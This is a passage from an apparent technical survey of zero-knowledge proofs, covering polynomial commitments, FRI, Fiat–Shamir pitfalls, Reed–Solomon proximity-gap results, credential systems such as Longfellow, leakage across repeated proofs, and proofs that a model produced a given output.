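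For n = 4,096, the verifier picks 12 random numbers for the rows and 12 for the columns, and sum-check takes 12 rounds. Combining the entries of A, B and C takes about n² multiplications for each matrix, roughly 50 million altogether, and the rounds add only tens of thousands more. Proving C correct therefore takes less than a thousandth as many multiplications as computing it did. The difference in running time is smaller, because a multiplication in a large field takes longer than one of small integers, and the prover also has to commit to the matrices. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix products, so this method is particularly useful for proofs about them.

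### Committing to a polynomial

In all these checks, the verifier needs the value of a hidden polynomial at a random point. If the prover could choose the polynomial after learning the point, it could make any check pass. So the prover commits to the polynomial first, and later proves the committed polynomial's value at that point. Most systems do this in one of two ways.

**Pairing-based commitments** use points on an elliptic curve to hide numbers. Anyone can add hidden numbers or multiply them by known ones, and a pairing operation lets the verifier check a single multiplication of two hidden numbers. A trusted setup picks a secret number τ and publishes hidden forms of τ, τ², τ³ and so on. The prover commits to the totals polynomial t by computing the hidden form of t(τ) from these published powers, without knowing τ.

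To prove that t(10) = 4, the prover uses the fact that t(X) − 4 is zero at 10 and so is a multiple of X − 10. The quotient is q(X) = 86X + 10. The prover sends the hidden value of q(τ), and the verifier uses the pairing to check that

t(τ) − 4 = q(τ) × (τ − 10).

For example, if τ is 20, then t(20) = 38 and q(20) = 81, and both sides equal 34. The proof is one elliptic-curve point, regardless of the polynomial's degree.

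If the prover knew that τ is 20, it could forge this proof. To claim that t(10) = 5, it would need a number that gives 33 when multiplied by 10, and 13 works, since 130 = 33 (mod 97). This is why someone has to destroy τ after the setup. In practice, many people take part in turn, each multiplying the previous secret by one of their own and proving that they did so correctly. An attacker would need every participant's secret, so the setup is safe if even one participant was honest and deleted theirs. The published powers are universal parameters, which work for every circuit up to some size, unlike the parameters used with vnTinyRAM.

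**Hash-based commitments** need no secret. The prover computes the polynomial's values at many more points than are needed to determine it, and publishes the root of a Merkle tree of these values. The values form a codeword of the Reed–Solomon error-correcting code. The verifier can't tell from the root whether the values come from a polynomial of low degree, so the prover also has to show that they do.

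A common test called FRI repeatedly halves a polynomial's degree. For example, suppose p(X) = 1 + 2X + 3X² + 4X³. The coefficients of its even powers give the polynomial 1 + 3Y, and those of its odd powers give 2 + 4Y. The verifier picks a random number, here 5, and the prover commits to the values of the folded polynomial (1 + 3Y) + 5(2 + 4Y) = 11 + 23Y. To check the folding at Y = 4, the verifier opens p(2) = 49 and p(−2) = −23. Half their sum gives the even part at Y = 4, which is 13, and a quarter of their difference gives the odd part, which is 18. The folded value must therefore be 13 + 5 × 18 = 103, which matches 11 + 23 × 4. Twenty foldings reduce a polynomial of degree about a million to a constant.

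A few such checks could miss a list that is wrong in only a few places, so the verifier repeats them at many random positions. Each repetition needs Merkle paths in every layer, and these paths make up most of the proof's size.

| | Pairing-based | Hash-based |
|---|---|---|
| Typical proof size | a few hundred bytes | tens to hundreds of kilobytes |
| Setup | secret randomness that someone must destroy | none |
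| Main assumptions | certain elliptic-curve problems are hard, and one setup participant was honest | hash collisions are infeasible to find, and far-off lists stay far off when combined |
| Effect of a large quantum computer | forged proofs | no efficient forgery known |

A large proof can still be quick to check. According to online notes on the hash-based scheme *WHIR*, verification takes a few hundred microseconds, compared with several milliseconds or more for earlier schemes.

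Someone with a large quantum computer could work out τ from the published parameters, using the kind of attack for which Babbush and colleagues designed their circuits. They could then forge new proofs, but might not be able to extract secrets from old ones, since many pairing-based systems have perfect zero knowledge. Microsoft Research's *Magnetar brings faster, simpler, quantum-ready zero-knowledge proofs* (2026) presents a system that accepts standard programming languages and is designed to resist quantum attacks.

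### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

In the protocols so far, the verifier must be present to pick the challenges. The **Fiat–Shamir transform** removes that need by computing each challenge as a hash of the statement and everything the prover has sent up to that point. In the sum-check example, the prover would hash g, the claimed sum and the line 5X + 3, and use the result as the challenge instead of the verifier's 5. Anyone can then check the proof by recomputing the hashes and running the verifier's checks. The system used with vnTinyRAM doesn't need this step, because its setup has already picked the random point and hidden it.

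The prover still can't choose the challenge directly, but it can now retry in private by changing its message slightly and hashing again. With an error of 2/97, a cheating prover would succeed after about 48 tries, so the error has to be small enough that it can't feasibly make enough tries to succeed. Some systems also make the prover solve a small puzzle before each challenge, which slows down every retry.

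Leaving something out of the hash can let a prover get a false claim accepted. Suppose a programmer forgets to include g. The cheating prover above claimed a sum of 12 and ended up needing g(5, 7) to be 75. Once it knows the challenges 5 and 7, it can replace g with 2a + 3b + 65ab, which equals 75 at that point. Because the hash omits g, the challenges don't change, and the verifier accepts the sum 12 for the new polynomial, whose true sum is 75. Several real systems have had this kind of bug. The fix is to hash the whole public statement along with every message.

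Even a correct implementation relies on an assumption about the hash function. The usual security proof treats it as a **random oracle**, a truly random function that nobody can describe by a formula. Every real hash function is a short public program, so none is a random oracle. Cryptographers had long known of protocols that are secure with a random oracle and insecure with every real hash function, but they had designed those protocols specifically to fail in this way.

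*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes such an attack on a standard protocol that developers had used in practice. The protocol is based on GKR, which applies sum-check to a circuit one layer at a time. For any hash function, the attack constructs a circuit for which a cheating prover can get a proof of a false statement accepted. Roughly, the circuit computes the hash itself, so it can compute the challenge in advance and make its errors cancel at that point.

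An attacker can also start from an honest circuit. Given any circuit and any output, Khovratovich and colleagues can build another circuit that computes the same function but lets them prove that output, even if it is false. A doctored age check could give the right answer to everyone who runs it, so testing it on ordinary inputs wouldn't reveal that it also allows a valid proof that a twelve-year-old is an adult.

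One repair is to use a hash that is too complex for the circuit to compute. This is hard to combine with a universal compiler, because its circuit is supposed to run any program within its limits, so the hash would have to take more steps than the limit allows. Another repair is to fix the circuit in advance and have experts inspect it, which stops the practical version of the attack because the attacker can't supply the circuit. Other versions use a circuit that doesn't depend on the hash at all, but they need a very deep circuit or further assumptions.

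In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security expert Bruce Schneier says that the attack extends a known problem to "slightly less weird (but still highly contrived) situations", and he doesn't expect it to break real systems. The attack uses contrived circuits, but it works on a natural protocol, so developers can no longer assume that Fiat–Shamir is safe for every circuit just because the protocol is natural. A system's safety depends partly on who is allowed to write the circuit.

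### Adding zero knowledge

The checks described so far are sound, but they leak information about the hidden values. When the prover reveals that t(10) = 4, it gives the verifier an equation that the three hidden totals must satisfy. In the sum-check example, the verifier learns from the line 5X + 3 that the two values of g with a = 0 add up to 3.

To hide the totals, the prover adds a random multiple of a polynomial that is zero at every row of the trace:

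t(X) + R × X(X − 1)(X − 2).

This doesn't change the values at 0, 1 and 2, so the constraints still hold. At X = 10, the added part is R × 720, or 41R mod 97. Since R is random, the revealed value is equally likely to be any of the 97 numbers, and the verifier learns nothing about the totals from it. The check also reveals the value at 11, so the prover needs a second random coefficient. The prover masks the weights and inputs in the same way.

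For sum-check, the prover commits to a second, random polynomial m and reveals its sum. The verifier picks a random number c, and they run the protocol on m + c × g. Each line the prover sends is now a random line plus c times the true one. The verifier can compute the expected total from c and the two claimed sums.

Hash-based systems also have to add a random string to each entry in the Merkle tree. The masking has to account for every value the verifier will see. A mask with too few random coefficients would leak information, but every proof would still verify, so ordinary tests wouldn't detect the leak.

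### Proofs of proofs

Checking a proof is a computation, so a compiler can turn it into constraints. A prover can then prove that it has a valid proof of some statement. This technique, called **recursion**, keeps proofs short however long the original run was. Suppose a zkVM has cut a run into 1,024 segments. The prover makes a proof for each segment, then replaces each pair of neighbouring proofs with a single proof that it has checked both. Each round halves the number of proofs, so only one remains after ten rounds.

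Recursion also combines the advantages of different systems. A prover might use a fast hash-based system for the main work, then make a small pairing-based proof that the large hash-based proof is valid. The final proof is a few hundred bytes long, which matters on a blockchain, where every byte costs money. But anyone who could forge the final proof wouldn't need a valid one underneath, so the combined system depends on the pairing-based proof's trusted setup and isn't safe from quantum computers, even if most of its layers are.

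Most of the constraints in a circuit that checks a hash-based proof are for recomputing hashes, which is why Poseidon and similar hash functions are popular in recursive systems.

The usual security proof assumes that the Fiat–Shamir hash is a random oracle, which has no code, but a recursive circuit must contain the hash function's code. So the proof for one layer doesn't automatically extend to a stack of them. Recursion also involves computing the hash inside the circuit, which the attack by Khovratovich and colleagues relies on. This doesn't make recursion insecure, but developers have to argue for its security separately. According to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed*, the foundation has asked zkVM teams for a formal argument of this kind by the end of 2026.

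### How much hash-based security has been proved

The number of random positions a hash-based verifier must check depends on how far it can assume a bad list is from any valid Reed–Solomon codeword. The **rate** ρ of a code is the length of the original data divided by the length of the codeword, so at a rate of 1/4 the codeword is four times as long as the data. A list is δ-far from the code if more than a fraction δ of its entries must change to make it a valid codeword. If the verifier can assume every bad list is δ-far, each random check catches a bad list with probability at least δ.

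Testing each of a trace's many columns separately would take too long, so the verifier combines them with random multipliers and tests the combination. A **proximity gap** guarantees that if any column is far from the code, the combination will be far too, except with a small probability. Cryptographers can prove this for δ up to 1 − √ρ, the Johnson radius. Many developers assumed that it also holds almost up to 1 − ρ, called capacity, because a larger δ means fewer checks and shorter proofs.

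At a rate of 1/4, reaching an error of 2⁻¹²⁸ takes about this many checks:

| δ | Checks |
|---|---|
| 37.5%, where at most one codeword is close enough | 189 |
| 50%, the Johnson radius | 128 |
| 75%, capacity | 64 |

Going from capacity to the Johnson radius doubles the number of checks for any code rate ρ, because two checks with an error of √ρ each are needed to match one check with an error of ρ.

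In November 2025, several papers showed that the assumption fails close to capacity. Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, disproved versions of it that FRI, WHIR and other systems rely on. Fenzi and Sanso (2025) found attacks that affect settings used in practice, for codes over an extension of a small field. zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps*, written soon after the first disproofs, estimates that a system could avoid the settings then known to be bad with proofs 2–3% larger. Using only settings in the proven range would roughly double proof size and checking time but hardly affect the prover.

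Most systems did not rely on the proven range. In August 2026, the Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* acknowledged that deployed systems aim for 128 bits of security but fully reach it only if the conjectures hold. It announced better.codes, a public contest in which people use AI agents to prove better bounds in Lean. The foundation had already started the Proximity Prize for proving or disproving the conjectures. Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi set out the open questions about them in *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (2026).

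One contestant proved a bound for a code of length 262,144 and rate 1/2 that tolerates 76,790 errors, about ten more than the Johnson radius. Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed the idea with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Their paper, *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity*, proves that over prime fields, the number of codewords near any list stays manageable up to any fixed distance below capacity. Researchers had been stuck at the Johnson radius for almost three decades. *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Jeronimo, 2026) soon extended the result to proximity gaps.

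This is compatible with the disproofs, which concern distances closer to capacity. Jeronimo's theorem holds at a fixed distance from capacity, say 5 percentage points, once the code is long enough. In the counterexample from *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026), the distance shrinks as the code gets longer, in proportion to 1/log n for a code of length n.

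The theorem doesn't yet let anyone shorten a proof. It bounds the number of bad multipliers by n^C out of q possible ones, where q is the size of the field and the exponent C depends on the distance from capacity. With n = 2²⁰ and q = 2¹²⁸, the bound is nontrivial only if C is below 6.4, and an error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ requires C to be at most 1.4. Jeronimo doesn't claim that the exponents are practical, or that the theorem identifies the largest safe δ. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (Chiesa, Weissenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a result by Dao, Kominers and Thaler with a much better error, of order n²/q, but that result holds only a limited distance past the Johnson radius.

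The new theorems also require the field to have a large characteristic, which is the smallest number of 1s that add up to 0. *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* (Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi, 2026) requires it to exceed the number of coefficients in the polynomial. Binary fields, which some systems use for speed, have characteristic 2. Dao, Kominers, Thaler and Zheng have ruled out any general bound of this kind for binary fields beyond the Johnson radius, so those systems can't rely on one past that point. *Combinatorial limitations of list-decoding Reed-Solomon codes* (2026) independently proves related limits.

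Even below the Johnson radius, the standard bound on the error of a random combination is about n/q for a code of length n over a field of q elements. With n = 2²⁰ and q = 2¹²⁸, that is 2⁻¹⁰⁸, which is 20 bits short of 128-bit security. Chiesa and colleagues recover most of those bits by having the verifier combine two columns f and g as f + (α + βx)g rather than f + αg, where α and β are random, so that the multiplier of g varies with the position x. At a rate of 1/4 and with δ at about 45%, the error bound falls to about 2⁻¹²². The new guarantee allows the columns to agree with valid codewords at one fewer position, which has almost no effect on security. A system could then use a smaller field for the same security. In a simple test protocol with a 128-bit target, this reduced the prover's response from 80 to 68 KiB.

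So a developer who wants proven security in late 2026 should stay within the Johnson radius and accept larger proofs.

### Doing without interaction or setup

Practical systems use a trusted setup or a hash function because the original definition of zero knowledge rules out single-message proofs for hard NP statements. Goldreich and Oren showed in 1994 that this definition also rules out perfect soundness, in which no false statement has an accepted proof.

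*Gödel in Cryptography* (Ilango, 2025) gets around this by changing the definition of zero knowledge. The ordinary definition requires a simulator to exist, while Ilango's requires only that nobody can efficiently *prove*, within a chosen logical system such as the standard axioms of mathematics, that no simulator exists.

The construction uses an unsatisfiable formula whose unsatisfiability has no short proof in the chosen logical system. To prove a statement S, the prover shows that "S is true or this formula is satisfiable" without revealing which half it has a witness for. Because the formula is unsatisfiable, S must be true, so no false statement has a proof. If the formula did have a satisfying assignment, a simulator could use it to make fake proofs without a witness for S, and no short proof in the system rules out such an assignment.

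If someone could use the proofs to extract the witness, the attack would be an efficient way to show that no simulator exists, which contradicts the guarantee. The same reasoning applies to every security property that one can test by running an attack and checking whether it works, so for these properties the new kind of proof is as good as ordinary zero knowledge.

The result depends on three unproved assumptions. The first is that single-message proofs can hide which of two witnesses the prover used, which follows from standard cryptographic assumptions. The second is a 1989 conjecture by Krajíček and Pudlák that no logical system has the shortest possible proofs of everything, even approximately. The third is that randomness doesn't fundamentally speed up computation. Ilango considers all three very plausible and proposes a concrete version for the standard axioms of mathematics, but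 its security is a further conjecture.

Compilers can't use Ilango's construction in place of a zkSNARK, because nothing in it makes the proofs short. It also lets anyone who receives a proof use it to convince others, which the colouring protocol prevents.

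## Tying hidden inputs to trusted public data

"There exists a salary above 30,000" is true, with 45,000 as a witness, so anyone can prove it, including someone with no income. "There exist weights with which this neural network approves the loan" is just as easy to prove, because a prover can make up weights that make it approve every loan. A compiler will turn either statement into a valid proof, but the verifier learns nothing about a real salary or a real model. Asking for a proof of knowledge doesn't help, since the prover knows the made-up values.

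The mistake is easy to make. A landlord who looks at a payslip checks that the salary is above 30,000, but he also sees who issued the payslip. When a proof hides the payslip, the program has to make that check too, so the statement needs another condition:

*there exists a salary s such that s is above 30,000 and s matches a public value that the verifier already trusts.*

A good test of any statement is whether someone with no genuine data could find a witness that the program accepts.

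Alghazwi, Davies-Batista and colleagues (2024) point out in *VPAS* that many systems that compute statistics from people's hidden inputs only check that each input lies in an allowed range. This stops someone from ruining an average by reporting a salary of a billion, but a person who earns 25,000 can still report 60,000.

Several kinds of **trusted public data** can supply the missing condition.

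| Kind | Public | Hidden | Whom the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | the signer's key | the document and its signature | the signer |
| Merkle root | the root | the record, its position and its path | whoever built the tree |
| Earlier commitment | the commitment and its date | the committed data | whoever recorded the date |
| Test set | questions and correct answers | the program that takes the test | whoever wrote the test |
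| Random draw | the result of the draw | the data it selects from | whoever ran the draw |
| Web session | the site's name and a commitment to the session | the pages | the site and whoever helped record the session |
| Sensor data | the device's key | the readings | the device's maker and installer |

### A salary in a published tree

Suppose a tax office has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) salary records and publishes the root R of their Merkle tree. Each record holds a salary s, a random string r and the hash of a key k that only the taxpayer knows. The office sends each taxpayer r, the record's position and the 20 neighbouring hashes on the path from the record to R. A tenant wants to show a landlord that she earns more than 30,000. Her program takes R and 30,000 as public inputs and works as follows.

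1. It hashes k, then hashes s, r and the result together to get the record's hash.
2. At each of the 20 levels, it puts the current hash and its neighbour in the order given by a hidden bit, and hashes the pair.
3. It checks that the final hash is R.
4. It checks that s − 30,001 lies between 0 and 2²⁰ − 1.

The 20 hidden bits give the record's position in the tree. Opening the record in the ordinary way would reveal this position and the salary, but here the landlord learns only that some record in the tree has a salary above 30,000 and that the prover knows its key. A tenant who earned 25,000 could claim 45,000 only by finding a collision in the hash function.

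The key ties the statement to her own record. Without it, she could use a better-paid colleague's record if she got hold of its contents and path. To stop someone from reusing her proof, the landlord can send a fresh random number; the program then hashes this number with k and outputs the result. But a well-paid friend could still make the proof for her. To prevent that, the record would have to include a name and the proof would have to reveal it, so the landlord would learn whose record it is.

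The amount of proving work depends mostly on the hash function. With SHA-256, hashing a pair of 32-byte values takes two blocks, so the path takes 40 blocks, and the record and key take two more. Frigo and shelat (2024), in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA*, count about 30,000 R1CS constraints per block, or about 1.26 million in total. Their system, Longfellow, doesn't use R1CS and proves 32 blocks in 0.52 seconds on a phone, so the tenant's proof should take around 0.7 seconds. A tax office that builds a new tree can reduce the count to several thousand constraints by using Poseidon instead.

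The landlord has to trust the office to put only true salaries in the tree. The office also has to show everyone the same root. If it made a separate tree for each taxpayer, each taxpayer's root would identify her.

### Fixing the data before the question

An earlier commitment shows that the prover chose the data before it knew what someone would ask, though not that the data is true. Suppose a lender publishes the hash of its scoring rules in January. In June, it can prove to a rejected applicant that those rules produced her score. Without the hash, it could invent new rules for each applicant. But the lender could publish fifty hashes in January and pick the most convenient one in June, so the scheme needs a public register that allows only one entry per lender. A company can commit to a model's weights in the same way.

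The statement "there exists a program that answers these 1,000 public test questions correctly" is always true, because the program can simply contain the answers. A high score is much stronger evidence of the program's ability if the prover committed to the program before the questions became public.

A random draw is useful when the prover checks only a sample. Suppose a company commits to its expense claims and has to prove that 100 of them have valid receipts. If it chooses the 100 itself, it will choose ones with valid receipts. If a fair draw chooses them and 5% of the claims are false, the sample misses every false claim with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The draw has to come after the commitment, because a company that could shuffle its claims and commit again after seeing the draw would need about 170 tries to get a clean sample.

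### Readings signed by a meter

An electricity meter that takes a reading every half hour reveals when its owner sleeps, cooks and goes away, but the supplier only needs the bill. In *ADSNARK*, Backes, Barbosa and colleagues designed an early system for this situation. A trusted source signs the data, the data's owner computes something from it, and a third party checks the result. The pricing rule can be fairly complicated. In one example, the first 3 units cost 2 each, the next 4 cost 5 each and the rest cost 8 each, so 9 units cost 42.

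The obvious method is to check every signature inside the proof, but checking the 1,344 signatures on four weeks of readings takes far more constraints than computing the bill.

ADSNARK moves this check outside the circuit. The meter gives each reading x a tag m + κx, where κ is a secret key and m is a secret number that depends on the reading's label, such as its date and time. The proof already contains a weighted sum of the readings, with weights fixed by the circuit, and the customer adds up the tags with the same weights.

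For example, working mod 97, let κ = 7, let the readings be 3 and 4, and let their secret numbers be 20 and 50. The tags are 20 + 7 × 3 = 41 and 50 + 7 × 4 = 78. With weights 2 and 5, the weighted sum of the readings is 2 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 26, and the weighted sum of the tags is 2 × 41 + 5 × 78 = 472, which is 84 mod 97. A supplier who knows the secrets computes 2 × 20 + 5 × 50 + 7 × 26, which is also 472. If the customer lowers the second reading to 1, she has to lower the weighted sum of the tags by 5 × 7 × 3 = 105, which she can't work out without κ. The labels stop her from leaving out an expensive half hour or counting a cheap one twice.

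A supplier who knows these secrets could also forge tags, so this kind of proof wouldn't convince a court. In a second version, the meter also signs a hidden form of each m. Anyone can then verify the proof, but its size grows with the number of readings.

| For 28 days of readings | Signatures inside the proof | ADSNARK, supplier has the secrets | ADSNARK, anyone can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to prove | 629 s | 18.4 s | 18.4 s |
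| Time to verify | 0.08 s | 0.04 s | 0.82 s |
| Proof size | 0.3 KB | 0.4 KB | 168 KB |

The 629-second figure is based on the assumption that checking a signature takes only 1,000 multiplications. Backes and colleagues call this assumption very optimistic, so the real gap was probably larger.

Some data, such as share prices or hospital records, arrives continuously. In *Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs on Signed Data*, Fiore and Tucker (2022) built SPHINX for such streams. For statistics over a moving window, such as an average of the latest values, it produced proofs 15 to 1,300 times faster than alternatives based on Marlin, a general-purpose zkSNARK, but the verifier had to do more work. Anthoine, Cozzo and Fiore later tried to reduce that work in *Verification-efficient Homomorphic Signatures for Verifiable Computation over Data Streams*.

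A sensor's signature authenticates only the data that reached the sensor. A customer who runs a cable around the meter can still produce a valid proof of a bill that is too low. Backes and colleagues also suggest that insurers could set premiums from a wearable health sensor, but a fitter person could wear it in the customer's place. Similarly, a photographer whose camera signs its pictures can prove that a published picture was cropped from a signed original without showing the rest, but the camera will also sign a photograph of a screen.

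### Records of web sessions

Most websites don't sign their pages. They protect traffic with TLS, in which the browser and the website share secret keys once a session has begun. A user who has those keys can forge a page from her bank that shows a balance of a million.

In *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification*, Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi list several systems that get around this, including TLSNotary and DECO. A user commits to the record of a session with a website, such as a bank's, and can later prove facts from it, such as an account balance. The bank doesn't have to change its website. To prevent forgery, TLSNotary and DECO split the session's keys between the user and a second party until the user has committed to the bank's reply, but the two can still forge any session record if they collude.

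The program also has to find the right value in the record. Suppose the user sends herself a payment with the note "balance: 1,000,000". A program that searches the record for the word "balance" might accept 1,000,000 as her balance. Celi and colleagues argue that a sound proof must show that the record follows its format's grammar and that the value is in the correct field.

Celi and colleagues also worry about what websites will ask users to prove. With a system that can prove anything about a private session, a website could demand proofs about its users' messages. They compare this to scanning people's devices, and want outsiders to be able to audit the statements users are asked to prove.

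### Identity wallets in 2025 and 2026

Digital driving licences and identity cards already carry a signature from an authority that verifiers trust. But governments sign them with ECDSA and SHA-256, which take many constraints to check in a zero-knowledge proof. Signature schemes that suit such proofs lack government approval, and ISRG's *Zero Knowledge Proofs from Credentials* estimates that replacing existing documents would take years. Two earlier systems for standard signatures took 54 to 160 seconds per proof and needed a trusted setup.

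Longfellow brought this down to about a second. In the licence format it supports, the issuer signs a file that contains a salted hash of each attribute (a hash that includes a random string), the expiry date and a public key belonging to the phone. The website and the phone share the issuer's key, the attribute (such as "age over 18: true"), the current time and a record of the website's request. Everything else stays hidden. The proof shows that

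- the issuer's signature on the file is valid,
- the file contains a hash of the attribute,
- the licence is valid at the current time, and
- the phone's security chip signed this request with the phone's key.

The last check is there to stop people from using copied licences. If a thousand people shared one licence, their proofs would look the same as proofs from a thousand different licences, so nobody could detect the copying from the proofs alone. The chip is meant to keep its key on the phone.

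Longfellow gets much of its speed from using two finite fields. It checks signatures in ECDSA's own field, whereas other systems simulate ECDSA's arithmetic in a field that suits the proof system, which takes 40 to 100 times as many operations. It checks SHA-256 in a binary field, where XOR is addition. The two checks run in separate circuits, so a cheating prover might use one licence for the signature and another for the hash. To prevent this, both circuits compute a random checksum of the values they share, and the two checksums must match.

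On a Pixel 6 Pro phone, Frigo and shelat measured 1.17 seconds to make a proof and 0.68 seconds to check it. The signature alone takes about 0.08 seconds, and most of the remaining time is spent hashing the file, which can be up to 2,231 bytes long. Checking is slow compared with the few milliseconds that a pairing-based proof takes. This is deliberate, because *ZK Credentials from ECDSA* (Frigo and shelat, 2025) assumes a small prover and a very large verifier. The prover's code and data must therefore fit in 1 MB and its working memory in half a gigabyte. The 2024 tests had about 86 bits of statistical security, below the usual 128-bit target.

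A rival system, Crescent, does most of its work once for each credential and reuses the result. This preparation takes 140 seconds for a mobile driving licence on a workstation, according to *Crescent Longfellow showdown* (2025).

Longfellow is already in Google Wallet, and Frigo, Geoghegan and Shelat name the dating app Bumble as a service that accepts its proofs (*Longfellow Zero Knowledge Credentials*). Stapelberg (2025) announced an age-verification service with Germany's Sparkasse, a network of 343 savings banks with more than 50 million customers (*We are announcing Sparkasse as our first national credential partner*). McConvey (2026) reports that World, which sells proof of personhood, has published an open-source toolkit for making zero-knowledge proofs on phones (*World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*).

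The European Union has moved more slowly. Its first identity wallet issues credentials in batches, and each credential works only once. *ECDSA-PoP* (2026) explains that security chips in ordinary phones can't perform the operations that older anonymous credentials need. According to slides by HPI, a German research institute, the EU's list of approved cryptography also doesn't include zero-knowledge proofs.

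One-time credentials stop two websites from recognising the same credential, but the issuer has seen every credential. If the issuer and a website compare records, they can identify the user. Longfellow's proof hides the values they would compare.

The EU has a separate age-checking app. In August 2026, the digital rights group EFF reported that the app's zero-knowledge features worked only in a closed demonstration version. A security researcher had used a simple browser extension to make the app accept the same "over-18" token repeatedly.

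EFF objects to zero-knowledge age checks, partly because it thinks issuers could track every use of a credential. AVPA, the age-verification industry's association, replies that a well-designed system prevents this. AVPA seems to be right about this, since a phone can make a Longfellow proof without contacting the issuer. However, a website may still ask the issuer whether it has cancelled a credential. Frigo and shelat suggest using a public list to check for cancellation inside the proof, but they haven't measured how well this would perform.

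EFF's other main objection is that issuers gain power over who can use the internet, and better cryptography doesn't address this. Celi and colleagues put the number of people without formal identification at about 850 million. None of them could make such a proof from an official ID, however old they are.

### What the answers give away

Even when every proof is flawless, a series of well-chosen questions can reveal the entire hidden input. A whole-number salary below 1,048,576 fits in 20 bits, so if a tenant who earns 41,300 answers each question with a proof, 20 threshold questions are enough to find the exact figure.

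| Question | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| At least 524,288? | no | 0 to 524,287 |
| At least 262,144? | no | 0 to 262,143 |
| At least 131,072? | no | 0 to 131,071 |
| At least 65,536? | no | 0 to 65,535 |
| At least 32,768? | yes | 32,768 to 65,535 |
| At least 49,152? | no | 32,768 to 49,151 |
| At least 40,960? | yes | 40,960 to 49,151 |

Thirteen more questions reduce the range to a single number. Refusing to answer may not help much, because a landlord will guess why someone proved that she earned over 32,768 but wouldn't prove that she earned over 49,152.

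Repeating a proof over time can reveal private information, just as asking extra questions can. A person who proves that she is under 18 on 1 March and over 18 on 1 May has revealed her date of birth to within two months. Celi and colleagues recommend telling users how much they have revealed across a series of proofs.

Commitments without a random string can leak salaries too, since anyone could try all 1,048,576 possible values. Publishing only the root wouldn't fully solve this, because each taxpayer's path starts with the hash of the neighbouring record. If records held only salaries, each taxpayer could work out a neighbour's salary from that hash.

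Proving membership in a small group also reveals a lot. A proof that someone belongs to a committee of three narrows her identity to three people. In a large tree, anonymity depends on how many records satisfy the statement. If four people in the tax office's tree earn more than 900,000, a proof of "above 900,000" must come from one of those four, even though the tree holds a million other records. Celi and colleagues warn that the credential's issuer, an age range and the user's location may together identify one person.

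### Limiting the leak

The simplest defence is to limit the questions. If the tenant's wallet allows only the thresholds 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000, repeated questions can reveal only which of four bands her salary is in. But a landlord who needs 35,000 has to ask for 40,000 and will turn away some people who qualify. A wallet could instead allow any threshold and cap the number of questions, but it would have to refuse some honest ones. Celi and colleagues suggest showing users the exact statement and letting them edit it before they make a proof, though they also list the extra effort for users as a problem with such systems.

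For statistics about many people, the prover can add random noise to the answer. The verifier then needs proof that the noise is genuine, since otherwise the prover could call any false answer "noisy". VerDP, a 2015 system, provided such proofs for differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the distribution of answers.

*PAC to the Future* (Repetto, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) uses a different guarantee, PAC (probably approximately correct) privacy, which limits the chance that someone can reconstruct a close approximation of the hidden data from the answer. The prover runs the calculation on many samples of data and sets the amount of noise according to how much the results vary. It proves that it did this correctly and publishes a hash of the noise settings. In a second proof, it shows that it used those settings to add noise to the real answer. The noise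 grows in proportion to 1/√β, where β is the limit on how much information the answer may reveal, so cutting β to a quarter doubles the noise.

Repetto and colleagues tested this on small datasets, such as 1,000 points for a clustering method, and measured the computation in zkVM cycles, not seconds. The cycle count grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples.

In this method, the verifier supplies the random seed because a program in a zkVM can't generate its own randomness. A verifier who asks for the same number twice, with different seeds, could apparently remove the noise. Suppose the true answer is 50 and the hidden noise scale is 4. With seeds 1.5 and −0.5, the verifier receives 56 and 48. The seeds differ by 2 and the answers by 8, so the scale must be 4 and the true answer 50. A safer method would combine seeds from both parties, with the prover committing to its own seed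 before it sees the verifier's.

Even when the seed is secret, a verifier can make the noise ten times smaller by averaging 100 answers with independent noise, so the number of questions still needs a limit. Noise also doesn't suit a question about one person, because a landlord has little use for a salary check that is sometimes randomly wrong.

Larger lists add little work for the prover. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the path, so going from a million to a billion adds only ten. But a list that large would be harder to trust, because several offices would have to merge their records, and one careless office could let in thousands of false ones. Frigo and shelat suggest a similar extension for licences, in which the proof hides the issuer and shows only that it is on a certified list. That would help residents of small states, but a website that distrusts one issuer could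 no longer reject only that issuer's licences.

### When the signed data is false

A proof based on false data will still be valid if the data is signed. If an employer reports 45,000 for someone who earns 25,000 and the tax office puts the false figure in its tree, her proof that she earns more than 30,000 will pass every check. The same is true if someone gets a false figure signed by bribing an official or stealing the signing key.

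A signature makes the signer responsible for the data. Backes and colleagues describe a company that proves facts about its accounts to auditors without showing them the books. The official bookkeeper signs the entries and is accountable for any false ones. This deters fraud only if someone occasionally compares the entries with real invoices, which the proof can't do.

Hiding the data also makes mistakes harder to correct. If the tax office discovers 500 false records, it can publish a new root without them. But it can't tell landlords which old proofs relied on those records, because the proofs hide which records they used.

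## Proving that a model produced a given output

People who use a language model over the internet see only its reply. A company could pass some questions to a cheaper model, or an attacker inside its server could alter the text, and the reply might still read well. Customers could rerun the model if the company published its weights, but Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues point out in *zkComposer* (2026) that weights are trade secrets that can cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

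A **proof of inference** lets customers check the reply while the weights stay secret. Its statement is:

*I know weights W and a random string r that match the published commitment c, and the model with weights W maps the input x to the output y.*

The commitment c, the input and the output y are public, as is the model's architecture, meaning the number and size of its layers and the operations in each. The witness consists of the weights W, r and every intermediate value. As with Alice's password, this has to be a proof of knowledge, because there are vastly more possible sets of weights than commitments. For almost any chosen y, some weights that match c and produce y probably exist, though nobody could find them.

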